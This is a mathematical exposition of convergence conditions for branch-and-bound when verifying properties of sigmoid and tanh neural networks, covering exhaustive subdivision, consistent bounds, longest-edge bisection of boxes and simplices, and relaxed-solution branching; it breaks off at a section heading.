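# Exhaustive subdivision and consistent bounds as convergence conditions for branch-and-bound on sigmoid and tanh networks

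## The two conditions and the theorem they support

Branch-and-bound is a family of algorithms for finding the smallest value of a function over a set, or for proving that the function stays above some level there. It is meant for nonconvex functions, which may have many local minima, so a method that only moves downhill can stop at one that is not the global minimum. Horst and Tuy (1990), in *Branch and Bound*, a chapter of their textbook *Global Optimization*, describe two operations: branching, which splits the feasible set into parts, and bounding, which determines lower (and often upper) bounds on the function over each part. The technique was developed on discrete problems such as the travelling salesman problem, and Liberti (2008), in *Introduction to Global Optimization*, dates the first paper using it on continuous variables to 1969.

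Branch-and-bound can check every alternative in a finite set, but it can subdivide a continuous interval forever, with no guarantee of settling the question. Horst and Tuy's theory gives conditions under which subdivision does settle it. Wechsung and Barton (2014), in *Global optimization of bounded factorable functions with discontinuities*, call Horst and Tuy's book the standard reference for this class of algorithms.

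### Proving that a network output is positive

Let h be one real-valued output of a trained neural network, and let B be a box of inputs, with an interval for each input coordinate. The task is to show that h(x) > 0 for every x in B. In image classification, h might be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, and B the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. A proof then shows that no such change gives the rival label the higher score. The property holds exactly when the minimum m of h over B is positive, and m is then the margin by which it holds.

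A hidden neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. The result is its pre-activation, z, to which it applies an activation function. The activation functions here are tanh(z) and the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both are S-shaped, and they differ only by scaling and shifting, since σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, so results for one carry over to the other.

Branch-and-bound attacks the task as follows.

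1. Put the whole box B on a list as the only region.
2. Take a region X from the list and compute a lower bound β(X), a number that h does not go below anywhere on X.
3. If β(X) > 0, the property holds on X. Discard X.
4. Otherwise evaluate h at some input in X. If the value is zero or less, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.
5. Otherwise split X into two or more smaller regions that together cover it, add these to the list and return to step 2. An empty list is a proof.

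When the aim is to find the minimum, the search compares lower bounds with the best value found so far instead of with zero. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (Fasiku and Tang, 2026) gives the usual current form, in which the search keeps the lowest function value found so far, U, and prunes every region whose lower bound is at least U. It always explores the region with the lowest bound next, and stops when that bound is within a chosen tolerance of U.

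Liberti works a small example by hand, minimising x/4 + sin x over −3 ≤ x ≤ 6 with a tolerance of 0.15. Since sin x is never below −1, the line x/4 − 1 lies under the function. This line and the tangents at the two endpoints give a lower bound of −1.53. A local search from x = 6 finds a value of 0.147 at x = 4.46, and Liberti splits the interval there. On the left part, the lower bound is still −1.53, but a local search from x = −3 reaches −1.42. This is within the tolerance of that bound, so the left part needs no further splitting. On the right part, the function stays above 0.11, so the minimum cannot be there.

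The regions form a tree, with B at the root and the parts of a region as its children. An infinite path is an endless nested sequence X₁ ⊃ X₂ ⊃ X₃ ⊃ … in which each region comes from splitting the one before. In a network, a split cuts either the box of inputs (an input split) or the interval containing a hidden neuron's pre-activation z (a hidden split). A hidden split adds a split constraint to each side, such as z ≤ 0.5 on one and z ≥ 0.5 on the other. Each resulting region consists of the inputs in B that satisfy every split constraint on the path from the root. These constraints can contradict one another, leaving the region with no inputs.

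### Relaxations, and the envelopes of tanh

Computing the exact minimum of h over a region is as hard as the original problem, so the search uses a relaxation, a simpler function or set that encloses the true one. The difference between a nonlinear term and its relaxation is the relaxation gap. For functions built from sums, products and functions of one variable, Wechsung and Barton use McCormick's method. It needs convex and concave relaxations of only the one-variable functions, which it combines step by step into a relaxation of the whole. In the networks considered here, the only nonlinear parts are the activation functions.

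The tightest convex function below tanh on an interval [l, u] is its lower envelope there, and the tightest concave function above it is its upper envelope. Since tanh is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, the case u ≤ 0 is easy: the lower envelope is tanh itself and the upper one is the chord between the end points. For l ≥ 0 the roles swap. If the interval contains zero in its interior, draw the line through (u, tanh u) that touches the curve at a point t < 0. The touching point solves

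tanh(u) − tanh(t) = (1 − tanh²(t)) · (u − t).

If t > l, the lower envelope follows tanh from l to t and then the line from t to u. Otherwise, it is the chord from l to u. The upper envelope follows from the symmetry tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

On [−1, 1] the equation gives t ≈ −0.458. The lower envelope is tanh up to that point and then the line −0.0546 + 0.816z, which reaches tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 at z = 1. By symmetry, the upper envelope is the line 0.0546 + 0.816z up to 0.458 and then tanh. Between −0.458 and 0.458 the envelopes are parallel lines with a vertical gap of 0.109. By the scaling rule, the lower envelope of the sigmoid on [−2, 2] is the sigmoid up to −0.917 and then the line 0.473 + 0.204z.

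The envelopes tighten quickly as the interval narrows. The second derivative of tanh has absolute value at most M ≈ 0.770, so subtracting the parabola (M/2)(z − l)(u − z) from tanh leaves a convex function on [l, u]. This function lies below the lower envelope, and the parabola's maximum is Mw²/8, where w = u − l. The relaxation gap is therefore at most about 0.097w², and halving the interval reduces this bound to a quarter of its value.

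A verifier can put the envelopes, or straight lines that enclose them, into one optimisation problem over the whole network. Bound propagation takes less computation. It replaces each activation with one lower and one upper line and carries these lines back through the layers until the output has a linear lower bound in the inputs, whose minimum over a box can be computed directly. Both methods first need an interval for each pre-activation, because the envelopes and lines depend on it. These stored intervals are called intermediate bounds.

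A network with two hidden neurons shows how such a bound can fail. Take

h(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x) + 0.05 on [−1, 1],

where the two tanh terms belong to two separate neurons that both receive x. The function equals 0.05 everywhere, so the property is true with margin 0.05. But a relaxation treats each neuron by itself. It lets the output of the neuron with the plus sign sink to the lower envelope while the output of the other rises to the upper envelope, at the same x. For x between −0.458 and 0.458 this gives

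(−0.0546 + 0.816x) − (0.0546 + 0.816x) + 0.05 ≈ −0.059,

and outside that range the envelopes draw together until they meet at −1 and 1, so nothing lower occurs. The root bound is −0.059, and the root fails.

Bound propagation gets the same −0.059 if it happens to choose these two parallel lines. It gets −0.633 with a valid but looser pair whose slope is 0.42, the slope of tanh at the ends of the interval. Interval arithmetic, which keeps only the range of each neuron's output, gets −1.473. All these bounds are negative, so the search has to split a region on which the function is constant.

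### Exhaustive subdivision and consistent bounds

Both conditions concern infinite paths. In *A scalable global optimization algorithm for stochastic nonlinear programs*, Cao and Zavala (2019) restate Horst and Tuy's definitions. A subdivision is exhaustive if the diameter of the regions tends to zero along every infinite path, so that the regions on each path shrink to a single point. Regions can keep getting smaller without meeting this condition. For example, a rule that trims an interval of length 1 to lengths 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on shrinks it at every step, but the length never falls below 1/2. For boxes, always cutting the longest edge in the middle avoids this problem.

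The other condition concerns the bounds. The limit of a path, X∞, is the set of points that belong to all of its regions. In the definition that Cao and Zavala quote, lower bounding is strongly consistent if the search can always refine a region it has not deleted, and if on every infinite path X∞ contains a feasible point and some subsequence of the lower bounds tends to the true minimum over X∞. The requirement of a feasible point matters when constraints can make a whole region infeasible. Horst and Tuy call the deletion of infeasible regions "certain in the limit" if no infinite path closes in on a set without feasible points. Cao and Zavala show that this always holds with exact subproblems and exhaustive subdivision, because an infeasible point has a small ball of infeasible points around it and the regions end up inside the ball. With a relaxation, it can take longer to detect that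 a region is infeasible.

The definition requires only that a subsequence converge, but the whole sequence converges if a child's bound is never below its parent's. A search can always ensure this by keeping the parent's bound whenever the newly computed one is lower. We assume from here on that it does.

Plain consistency requires that, along every infinite path, the gap between the best value found and the lower bound of the current region tends to zero. Despite the names, strong consistency does not imply consistency, because it does not restrict which points the search evaluates. Suppose a function on [0, 1] equals 1 everywhere except at x = 1/3, where it equals 0, and the search halves intervals and evaluates their midpoints. Exact lower bounds on the intervals containing 1/3 are 0, as strong consistency requires, but no midpoint equals 1/3, so the best value found stays at 1. To exclude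 such cases, Wechsung and Barton, who treat discontinuous functions, must also assume that near some minimiser the function comes close to its minimum on a set with positive volume.

No such assumption is necessary for a continuous function under exhaustive subdivision. The points evaluated on a path converge to its limit point, so the function values at those points converge to the value at the limit. The lower bounds converge to the same value, so the gap between them and the function values goes to zero.

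The rule for selecting the next region is bound-improving if the search always returns, after finitely many steps, to a region with the lowest lower bound. The simplest such rule selects a region with the lowest bound at every step. Without this property, a search could refine one half of the domain forever and never refine the region with the lowest bound in the other half.

### The Horst-Tuy theorem

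Let f be a continuous function with minimum f* over a closed and bounded set, and suppose a branch-and-bound search for f* runs forever. After step k, let Lₖ be the lowest lower bound among the remaining regions and Uₖ the best value found. If the selection is bound-improving, Lₖ tends to f* when the lower bounding is strongly consistent, and both Lₖ and Uₖ tend to f* when the bounding is consistent.

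1. Lₖ never falls, because children inherit at least their parent's bound. It also never exceeds f*. As long as a region with a minimiser in it remains, its bound is at most f*. The search discards such a region only when its bound is at least Uₖ, which forces Uₖ = f*, and from then on every surviving region has a bound below f*. So Lₖ rises to some limit L ≤ f*.
2. The selection picks a region with the lowest bound infinitely many times. Mark those regions. The root has infinitely many marked descendants but only finitely many children, so at least one child also has infinitely many. Move to that child and repeat. This traces an infinite path.
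3. Every region X on the path has a marked descendant Y. When the search picked Y, at step k say, its bound equalled Lₖ. Hence β(X) ≤ β(Y) = Lₖ ≤ L, and no bound on the path ever exceeds L.
4. By strong consistency the bounds on the path tend to the minimum of f over X∞, and that minimum is at least f*. So f* ≤ L. Together with L ≤ f* from the opening step, L = f*.

Under plain consistency, only the last step changes. Along the path, β(X) ≤ L ≤ f* ≤ Uₖ. Since Uₖ − β(X) tends to zero, β(X), L and Uₖ all converge to f*.

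Liberti, following Tuy, argues by contradiction. Suppose some point had a better value than the final best value. It could not lie in a discarded region or in one that the search never subdivides again, so the search would have to subdivide the regions containing it forever. The point would then lie in the limit of an infinite sequence of nested regions, where exhaustive subdivision and consistent bounds rule out such points.

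The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, so the search may never stop. Liberti notes that most implementations therefore settle for ε-optimality and stop once the upper and lower bounds are within ε of each other. A convergent search reaches that state after finitely many steps for every ε > 0.

### The version for verification

Verification is easier than locating the minimum, because the search only has to raise the lower bounds above zero. When the margin is positive, the search can do this before the bounds are exact.

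Suppose m > 0 and the lower bounding is strongly consistent. Then the search tree is finite.

The proof reuses the descent from the theorem. If the tree were infinite, the root would have infinitely many descendants, so one of its finitely many children would too, and repeating this argument gives an infinite path. The search kept every region on this path, so every bound on it is at most zero. But by strong consistency the bounds tend to the minimum of h over X∞, which contains at least one input of B, and h is at least m there. Since m is positive, bounds that never exceed zero cannot tend to this minimum, so the tree is finite.

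This argument does not depend on the selection rule. For a true property with a positive margin, depth-first, breadth-first and lowest-bound-first searches all finish, since each must exhaust a finite tree. For a false property, the order can matter. For example, if h touches zero at a single input in the left half of the box and falls below zero in the right half, a depth-first search that enters the left half first can keep splitting around that input and never reach the counterexamples in the right half.

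Branch-and-bound may not terminate when the minimum of h is exactly zero. Take h(x) = (x − 1/3)² on [0, 1], with halving and evaluation at midpoints. The interval that contains 1/3 never has a positive lower bound, since h is zero there, and the search never finds a counterexample, since no midpoint equals 1/3. It therefore runs forever, even with better relaxations. Adding a tolerance ε > 0, so that a region X is discarded as soon as β(X) > −ε, makes the tree finite again. This amounts to verifying h + ε, whose margin is ε, so it proves only that h stays above −ε.

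Even a positive margin m can require many regions if it is small. If the bound on a region of width w differs from the true minimum by at most Cw², every region narrower than √(m/C) passes. A margin a hundred times smaller may therefore require regions up to ten times narrower, and splitting along n inputs can then produce 10ⁿ times as many regions. The exponent 2 is the convergence order of the bounding scheme, which Kannan and Barton treat as one measure of a branch-and-bound algorithm's efficiency in *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems*.

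A search that converges in theory can still be too slow to be useful if its bounds are loose. On a heat-exchanger design problem with two free temperatures, Wechsung and Barton's search produced no result after solving 100,000 lower-bounding problems with interval arithmetic, but finished after 3,290 with linearised convex relaxations.

A stall is an infinite path along which the bounds never determine whether the property holds, even though it holds with a positive margin. By the finite-tree argument, a stall can occur only where strong consistency fails.

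### How the conditions relate

The most common way to obtain strong consistency is to combine exhaustive subdivision with bounds whose error vanishes as the region shrinks. The regions on a path shrink to a point x̄. Because h is continuous, its minimum over these regions tends to h(x̄), and the bounds tend to the same limit because their error vanishes. *Exact Real Search* (2024) lists the same conditions for intervals: a continuous function, branching that drives the width of the widest interval to zero, and bounding that drives the distance between lower and upper estimates to zero.

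Exhaustive subdivision alone does not guarantee convergence. Suppose a verifier computes the envelopes of the two-neuron example once, on [−1, 1], and then splits the input interval without recomputing them. The lower bound remains −0.059 on every interval around x = 0, however short, so the search stalls.

The same example shows that strong consistency is sufficient for a finite tree but not necessary. If the constant in the network were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the root bound would be 0.091 and the search would end before its first split. Bounds that retain an error of at most r in the limit still prove every property whose margin exceeds r.

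Consistency does not require exhaustive subdivision. For example, suppose a search minimises x₁² over the square [−1, 2]² and halves only the x₁ interval. It takes a crude lower bound from the interval product of x₁ with itself and evaluates the function at midpoints. At the root, the lower bound is −2 and the midpoint value is 0.25, a gap of 2.25. On the half that contains the minimum, −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, the bound is −0.5 and the value is 0.0625, a gap of 0.5625. Another cut reduces the gap to 0.1406. Each halving divides the gap by four, so it tends to zero even though every region is still 3 units long in the x₂ direction. The regions shrink to a line segment, which is harmless because the function is constant along it.

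Practical algorithms use this freedom. Cao and Zavala study problems in which a planner fixes some variables before knowing which of several scenarios will occur and chooses the rest afterwards. Their search splits only the variables fixed early. It solves the remaining problem for each scenario to global optimality, so the unsplit variables contribute no error in the limit, and the proof requires only exhaustive subdivision of the early variables. *RS-ORT* (Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua, 2025) applies the same argument to training regression trees and splits only the variables that describe the tree. Its appendix relies on each child region having a smaller diameter than its parent, which does not guarantee exhaustiveness, as the trimmed interval above shows. The branching rule gives a stronger guarantee, provided the cuts are not too lopsided, because it fixes the yes-or-no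 variables and then cuts the threshold whose interval is widest after a weighting by depth, so no threshold is left uncut forever.

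## Bisecting the longest edge of a box or simplex

The simplest exhaustive subdivision of a box always cuts the longest edge in the middle. It is exhaustive because, if the longest edge of an n-dimensional box has length L, every box reached after n successive cuts has edges of length at most L/2.

Suppose instead that edge i, the edge in coordinate i, were still longer than L/2. Then no cut on the path can have divided it, because a single cut would have shortened it to L/2 or less. All n cuts were therefore made on the other n − 1 edges, so some edge j was cut at least twice. Just before its second cut, edge j was at most L/2 long and edge i was longer, so the rule would not have cut edge j. This contradiction proves the claim.

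After kn cuts, the longest edge is at most L/2ᵏ and the diameter is at most √n · L/2ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. These bounds hold whichever half the path follows at each cut, and whichever edge the rule selects when several are equally long.

A 4 by 1 rectangle shows the pattern. Here the rule takes x₁ when the edges are equal.

| Cuts | Edge cut last | Region | Longest edge | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
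| 0 | none | 4 × 1 | 4 | 4.12 |
| 1 | x₁ | 2 × 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 2 | x₁ | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | x₁ | 0.5 × 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 4 | x₂ | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | x₁ | 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

The third cut leaves the longest edge at 1, so a single cut does not always shorten it, but any two consecutive cuts at least halve it.

The cuts need not fall in the middle. If each one leaves at least a fixed fraction λ > 0 of the edge on each side, the same proof works with (1 − λ)L in place of L/2. The proof does not cover the interval that shrinks from 1 to 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, because its cuts remove 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/10 and so on of what is left, and no fixed λ > 0 lies below all these fractions.

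### A neglected coordinate

A rule that disregards edge lengths may never cut some coordinate. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₂² − x₂ + 0.5 has a minimum of 0.25 on the unit square, at x₂ = 0.5, so f > 0 throughout the square. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, and for x₂ in [0, 1] it gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

Suppose the rule always cuts x₁. The regions become strips of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but x₂ still ranges over all of [0, 1]. The regions along each infinite path shrink to a segment of length 1 in the x₂ direction, and the search stalls because the bound is −0.5 on every strip. A tighter bounding method would prove this particular property at the root, but the search also stalls on the two-neuron example if we add a second input that neither neuron uses and cut only that input, because the bound stays at −0.059.

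Always cutting x₂ settles the property in four cuts, which produce 5 regions. The first cut gives bounds of 0 and −0.25. Neither is positive, so each half is cut again. Only the part with 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.75 then lacks a positive bound, and cutting it once more gives 0.125 and 0.141. Longest-edge bisection also finishes, but with 28 regions, because each round of cuts in x₁ doubles the number of regions without improving any bound. A good rule would favour the coordinates whose cuts improve the bounds, without neglecting any that turn out to do so later.

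### Which direction rules converge

Csendes and Ratz determined which rules are safe for a search based on interval arithmetic in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization* (1997). Their search bounds the function and its partial derivatives on each box, and always halves a box with the lowest lower bound. It also applies a monotonicity test, which discards a box if some partial derivative cannot be zero there. The test can discard a minimiser on the boundary of the original box, so they assume that at least one minimiser has all partial derivatives equal to zero.

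They call a rule balanced if, for every function and starting box, it cuts every coordinate of positive width infinitely often on each infinite path that the search follows. They prove that the widths of the boxes selected for cutting tend to zero if and only if the rule is balanced. Halving a width infinitely often takes it to zero, whereas a coordinate cut only finitely many times keeps a positive width. The equivalence depends on cutting at midpoints, as the trimmed interval shows.

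With a balanced rule, the error of the interval bounds goes to zero as the box widths do, and the search converges to global minimisers. Csendes and Ratz also prove a near-converse. If the search converges on some problem even though the rule neglects a coordinate, then the function equals its minimum everywhere on some box that has positive width in every neglected coordinate. The earlier search for the minimum of x₁² on a square, which never cut x₂, is an example.

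They compared four rules. Each gives every coordinate a score and cuts the one with the highest.

- Rule A uses the length of the edge, so it is longest-edge bisection.
- Rule B, from Hansen and Walster, multiplies the length by the width of the interval that encloses the partial derivative in that coordinate.
- Rule C, from Ratz, multiplies the length by the largest absolute value in that interval.
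- Rule D divides the length by the smallest absolute value of the coordinate on the edge, unless the edge contains zero, in which case it uses the length itself.

Ratz and Csendes (1995), in *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, illustrate the difference with the product x₁x₂x₃, where x₁ lies in [0, 1], x₂ in [−10, 20] and x₃ in [1000, 2000]. The product ranges from −20,000 to 40,000. Rule A cuts x₃, which has by far the longest edge, and the lower bounds on the two halves are −15,000 and −20,000. Rule B gives x₁ and x₂ the same score, 60,000, and cuts x₁ because it has the lower index, with bounds of −10,000 and −20,000. Rules C and D both cut x₂, with bounds of −20,000 and 0. If the search has already found a value of −10,000, it can immediately discard the half with bound 0, but after Rule A's cut it must search both halves.

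Rules A and D are balanced. Rule C is not, but it stops cutting a coordinate only when this is harmless. Suppose it cuts x₁ infinitely often and x₂ only finitely often. The score of x₁ tends to zero with its edge length, and the score of x₂ must also tend to zero, or the rule would eventually cut x₂ again. Since the edge of x₂ stays the same length after its last cut, the largest absolute derivative in x₂ must tend to zero, so in the limit the function does not depend on x₂. Csendes and Ratz give the example x₁²x₂⁴ on the unit square, where x₁ is the coordinate left uncut. On a box where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, d], the scores are 2d⁴ for x₁ and 4d⁴ for x₂, so Rule C always cuts x₂. The boxes shrink to the segment x₂ = 0, where every point is a minimiser.

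Rule B needs the monotonicity test for the same guarantee, because its score is zero whenever the derivative is constant, even if that constant is not zero. For x₁ + x₂², the derivative in x₁ is always 1, so without the test Rule B cuts only x₂. On the square [−1, 1]², the lower bound is exact, at −1, but the function values at the midpoints tend to 0. The gap between the upper and lower bounds therefore stays near 1, and the bounding is not consistent. This does not affect a verifier that needs only lower bounds. However, if the same function is written as 2x₁ − x₁ + x₂², interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −3. The derivative in x₁ is still exactly 1, so Rule B still never cuts x₁ and the lower bound never improves.

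### Longest edge against derivative-based rules

Csendes and Ratz ran the four rules on 39 test problems and stopped each search once the interval enclosing the function on the selected box was narrower than 0.01. In the table, relative effort is each rule's number of function evaluations as a percentage of Rule A's, averaged over the problems. The last column gives the largest number of boxes held in memory on any problem.

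| Rule | Function evaluations in total | Average relative effort | Largest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,095,219 | 100% | 68,714 |
| B | 306,085 | 93% | 13,898 |
| C | 285,829 | 93% | 12,855 |
| D | 5,743,559 | 202% | 486,382 |

Most of Rule C's almost fourfold advantage over longest-edge bisection in the totals comes from one problem, a simplified real-life parameter estimation with five variables, which took 971,103 evaluations under Rule A and 174,009 under Rule C. Without that problem, Rule C's total is only about 10% below Rule A's. Rule D did badly mainly because of the Goldstein-Price function, a standard test problem in two variables, on which it ran for more than two days while Rule A took about nine minutes.

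The order can reverse on individual problems. On the Kowalik problem, Rule D needed 31 evaluations and Rule A needed 153, while on the Box problem, Rules B and C needed nearly twice as many as Rule A. The average saving was somewhat larger in the study by Ratz and Csendes, where the search takes boxes with equal bounds in order of age, at 15% for Rule B and 19% for Rule C. *A review of subdivision direction selection in interval methods for global optimization* (Csendes and Ratz, 1996) reports the same conclusions for a search with interval Newton steps and other accelerating devices.

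Csendes (2007), in the encyclopedia article *Interval Analysis*, still recommends longest-edge bisection when a program can bound only the function and not its derivatives. Csendes also describes a later experiment that compared the possible cuts. The cuts that made the function's enclosing intervals narrowest had long been thought best, but they were less efficient than those that gave the worse half the highest lower bound. Raising that bound is also the more natural aim for verification, since the worse half is the one likely to need further cuts.

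### Simplices

According to Karhbet and Kearfott's *Range Bounds of Functions over Simplices, for Branch and Bound Algorithms*, most branch-and-bound programs for continuous problems use boxes, but some use simplices. An m-dimensional simplex is the convex hull of m + 1 points that do not all lie in a space of lower dimension. It is a triangle for m = 2 and a tetrahedron for m = 3. Simplices suit problems whose variables are shares of a whole, such as the proportions of ingredients in a blend, because the nonnegative vectors whose entries add up to 1 form a simplex.

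To bisect a simplex, take the midpoint M of its longest edge. One half has M in place of one end of that edge, and the other half has M in place of the other end. Kearfott (1978), in *A proof of convergence and an error bound*, proved that after p such bisections no resulting simplex has a diameter greater than

(√3/2)^⌊p/m⌋

times the original one, where ⌊p/m⌋ is p/m rounded down. Longest-edge bisection of simplices is therefore exhaustive too.

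The constant √3/2 comes from the formula for the median of a triangle. If an edge has length c and another corner lies at distances a and b from its ends, the squared distance from that corner to the midpoint is a²/2 + b²/2 − c²/4. If the edge is the longest, a and b are at most c, so the squared distance is at most 3c²/4. Every new edge is therefore at most √3/2 ≈ 0.866 times as long as the bisected edge.

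The exponent follows from counting corners. Let L be the initial diameter, and call an edge long if it exceeds 0.866L. Only an edge between two original corners can be long, and cutting it removes one of those corners from each half. A simplex starts with m + 1 original corners, so after m cuts of long edges a region has at most one left and therefore no long edges. If a region has no long edges before then, its diameter is already at most 0.866L, and later cuts cannot increase it.

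The bound is exact for two cuts of an equilateral triangle with side 1. The first cut gives triangles with sides 1, 0.5 and 0.866, and the second splits each of these into one with all sides 0.5 and one with sides 0.5, 0.5 and 0.866. But the bound is loose over many cuts. Since 0.866⁵ ≈ 0.487, it guarantees a halved diameter only after 5m cuts, compared with n cuts to halve the longest edge of a box. *On faster convergence of the bisection method for all triangles* gives a sharper bound on the diameter for m = 2. After an initial phase that depends on the triangle, this bound halves each time every triangle is bisected twice, the same rate as for a rectangle.

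In three dimensions, a simplex often has several edges tied for longest. Each half of a regular tetrahedron has three, and the choice of which to bisect affects the shapes of later pieces but not Kearfott's bound. Aparicio, Casado and colleagues, in *On the Minimum Number of Simplex Shapes in Longest Edge Bisection Refinement*, found that the best choices produce eight different shapes. Having few shapes makes it easier to predict how much work remains in a region. The simplicial search of G.-Tóth, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *On Dealing with Minima at the Border of a Simplicial Feasible Area*, also bisects the longest edge.

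*On generalized bisection of n-simplices* (Horst, 1997) extends the result to cuts away from the midpoint. The cut must still be on a longest edge, but it may fall anywhere that leaves at least a fraction λ of the edge on each side, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1/2. The median formula then gives a factor of √(1 − λ(1 − λ)) in place of √3/2, and the corner-counting argument still applies unchanged. With λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.954, and guaranteeing a halved diameter takes 15m cuts instead of 5m.

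### Occasional longest-edge cuts are not enough

Always cutting a longest edge rules out cutting a shorter edge that would improve the bound more. A common compromise is to let a heuristic choose most of the cuts and to insert a longest-edge cut at regular intervals. Dickinson's *On the Exhaustivity of Simplicial Partitioning* (2012; journal version 2014) shows that this does not guarantee an exhaustive subdivision, although published articles had relied on it to do so.

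One of Dickinson's counterexamples starts from an equilateral triangle with side 1 and makes every third cut a longest-edge cut. The two heuristic cuts before each longest-edge cut both split the side opposite a corner t, leaving three slivers that meet at t. The longest-edge cut cannot divide all three, so at least one remains uncut, and the next two heuristic cuts divide that one in the same way. Each uncut sliver extends from t to the opposite side, so its diameter is at least the height of the triangle, 0.866.

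In that example, the longest-edge cuts are always made elsewhere in the partition. But requiring them on every path does not help either, as another of Dickinson's triangles shows. Its corners are A, B and C, its sides again have length 1, and we follow a single path.

1. Cut AB at a point P that lies 1/8 of the way from B to A, and keep the triangle PBC.
2. The longest edge is now BC. Cut it at its midpoint M and keep the triangle MPC.
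3. Rename M as A and P as B, and repeat with P at 1/16 of the way, then 1/32, and so on.

Each longest-edge cut removes B from the region, but P remains, and P is almost as far from C as B was. After 2, 4, 6 and 8 cuts the diameter is 0.944, 0.916, 0.902 and 0.895, and it levels off near 0.888. Dickinson proves that it stays above 0.57. Every second cut bisects the longest edge, but the triangles flatten onto a segment instead of shrinking to a point. The construction works only because the first cut in each round becomes more and more lopsided, which a fixed λ would prevent.

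These errors affected the problem of verifying that a symmetric matrix Q is copositive, meaning that xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. It is enough to check those vectors whose entries add up to 1. Bundfuss and Dür published a branch-and-bound test for this in 2008. The test passes a simplex when uᵀQv ≥ 0 for all corners u and v. Otherwise it cuts an edge where this product is negative, with longest-edge cuts made in between. Bundfuss and Dür stated that the diameters of the simplices would tend to zero.

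Dickinson refutes the statement with a regular tetrahedron of side 1, alternating heuristic and longest-edge cuts. Each longest-edge cut splits the piece that the heuristic has just split off, so the other piece always keeps three edges of length 1. Every heuristic cut halves an edge longer than 0.65, so the counterexample would still work if cutting very short edges were banned. For a later version of the test, *An improved algorithm to test copositivity* (Sponsel, Bundfuss and Dür, 2011) assumes that refinement shrinks the diameters.

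The problem in the tetrahedron is that neighbouring simplices share edges, and cutting an edge in one simplex leaves it whole in the others. Dickinson therefore cuts the chosen longest edge in every simplex that contains it. If the heuristic cuts also respect a fixed λ and avoid edges shorter than a fixed fraction of the largest diameter, the subdivision is exhaustive. This is because the partition has only finitely many long edges at any stage, no cut creates a new one, and the regular longest-edge cuts eventually eliminate them.

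The copositivity test does not need the restriction on short edges. Suppose the minimum μ of xᵀQx over the simplex is positive, and let ‖Q‖ be the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of Q. An edge on which uᵀQv is negative must be longer than √(2μ/‖Q‖), so the heuristic never cuts a shorter one. But for any given length, an endless search with shared longest-edge cuts would eventually have to cut a shorter edge. The test therefore finishes after finitely many cuts.

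## Cutting where the relaxation has its solution

Minimising a relaxation over a region gives a lower bound and the point where the relaxation reaches it, called the relaxed solution. Many solvers cut at this point instead of at the midpoint because an envelope equals its function at both ends of an interval. After the cut, the relaxed solution is an end of both new intervals, so the relaxation gap there is zero in both, and that point cannot cause the same poor bound again.

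These cuts need not shrink the regions to a point. For example, suppose we cut [0, 1] at 1/2 + 1/4, then at 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on, keeping the left piece each time. Every piece contains [0, 1/2], so the pieces shrink to that interval and the subdivision is not exhaustive.

A search can produce such creeping cuts on its own. Let f(x) = 1/4 − x for x ≤ 1/2 and f(x) = −x² for x ≥ 1/2, and minimise x² + f(x) over [0, 1]. The sum equals (x − 1/2)² on the left half and 0 on the right half, so its minimum is 0. Only f needs relaxing, because x² is convex. Since f is concave, its lower envelope on [0, u] is the chord between the endpoints. For u > 1/2 the relaxed sum is x² − 2cx + 1/4 with c = u/2 + 1/(8u), which is minimised at x = c. The search cuts there, so c becomes the right end of the next left piece.

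| Left piece | Relaxed solution | Lower bound | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.625 | −0.1406 | 0 |
| [0, 0.625] | 0.5125 | −0.0127 | 0 |
| [0, 0.5125] | 0.50015 | −0.00015 | 0 |

The recursion for c is Newton's method for the square root of 1/4, so the cuts approach 1/2 without reaching it. Every left piece is longer than 1/2, yet the lower bounds tend to the true minimum. If we add 0.05 to the function, this rule proves that the result is positive with one cut, which gives lower bounds of 0.037 and 0.015 on the two pieces, while bisection needs two cuts.

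### Falk and Soland's algorithm

*An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems* (Falk and Soland, 1969) deals with separable functions, which are sums φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ) of functions of one variable each. The variables lie in a box and may have to satisfy further constraints, which we assume are convex for now. The example above has this form if we give its two terms separate variables and add the constraint x₁ = x₂. A network with one hidden layer also has this form, because its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms tanh(zᵢ), with linear equations relating the pre-activations zᵢ to the inputs.

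On each region the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the lower envelope of each φᵢ on the current interval of xᵢ.
2. Minimise the sum of the envelopes over the region, subject to the constraints. The minimum is the lower bound β, and the point where it occurs is the relaxed solution x̂.
3. Evaluate the true function f at x̂ and update the best value found.
4. For each variable, compute the relaxation gap at x̂, which is φᵢ(x̂ᵢ) minus the value of its envelope there.
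5. Take the variable with the largest gap and cut its interval at x̂ᵢ.

The gaps add up to f(x̂) − β, so a region in which every gap is zero needs no further cuts.

Falk and Soland consider this largest-gap rule and one other. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Nonconvex Separable Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Hübner, Gupte and Rebennack, 2025) summarises when each converges. The largest-gap rule converges if the function is continuous. The other rule, which creates more than two regions at each step, also converges for functions with jumps if they are lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that the value at a jump is no higher than the values the function approaches from either side.

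### Why the gap closes

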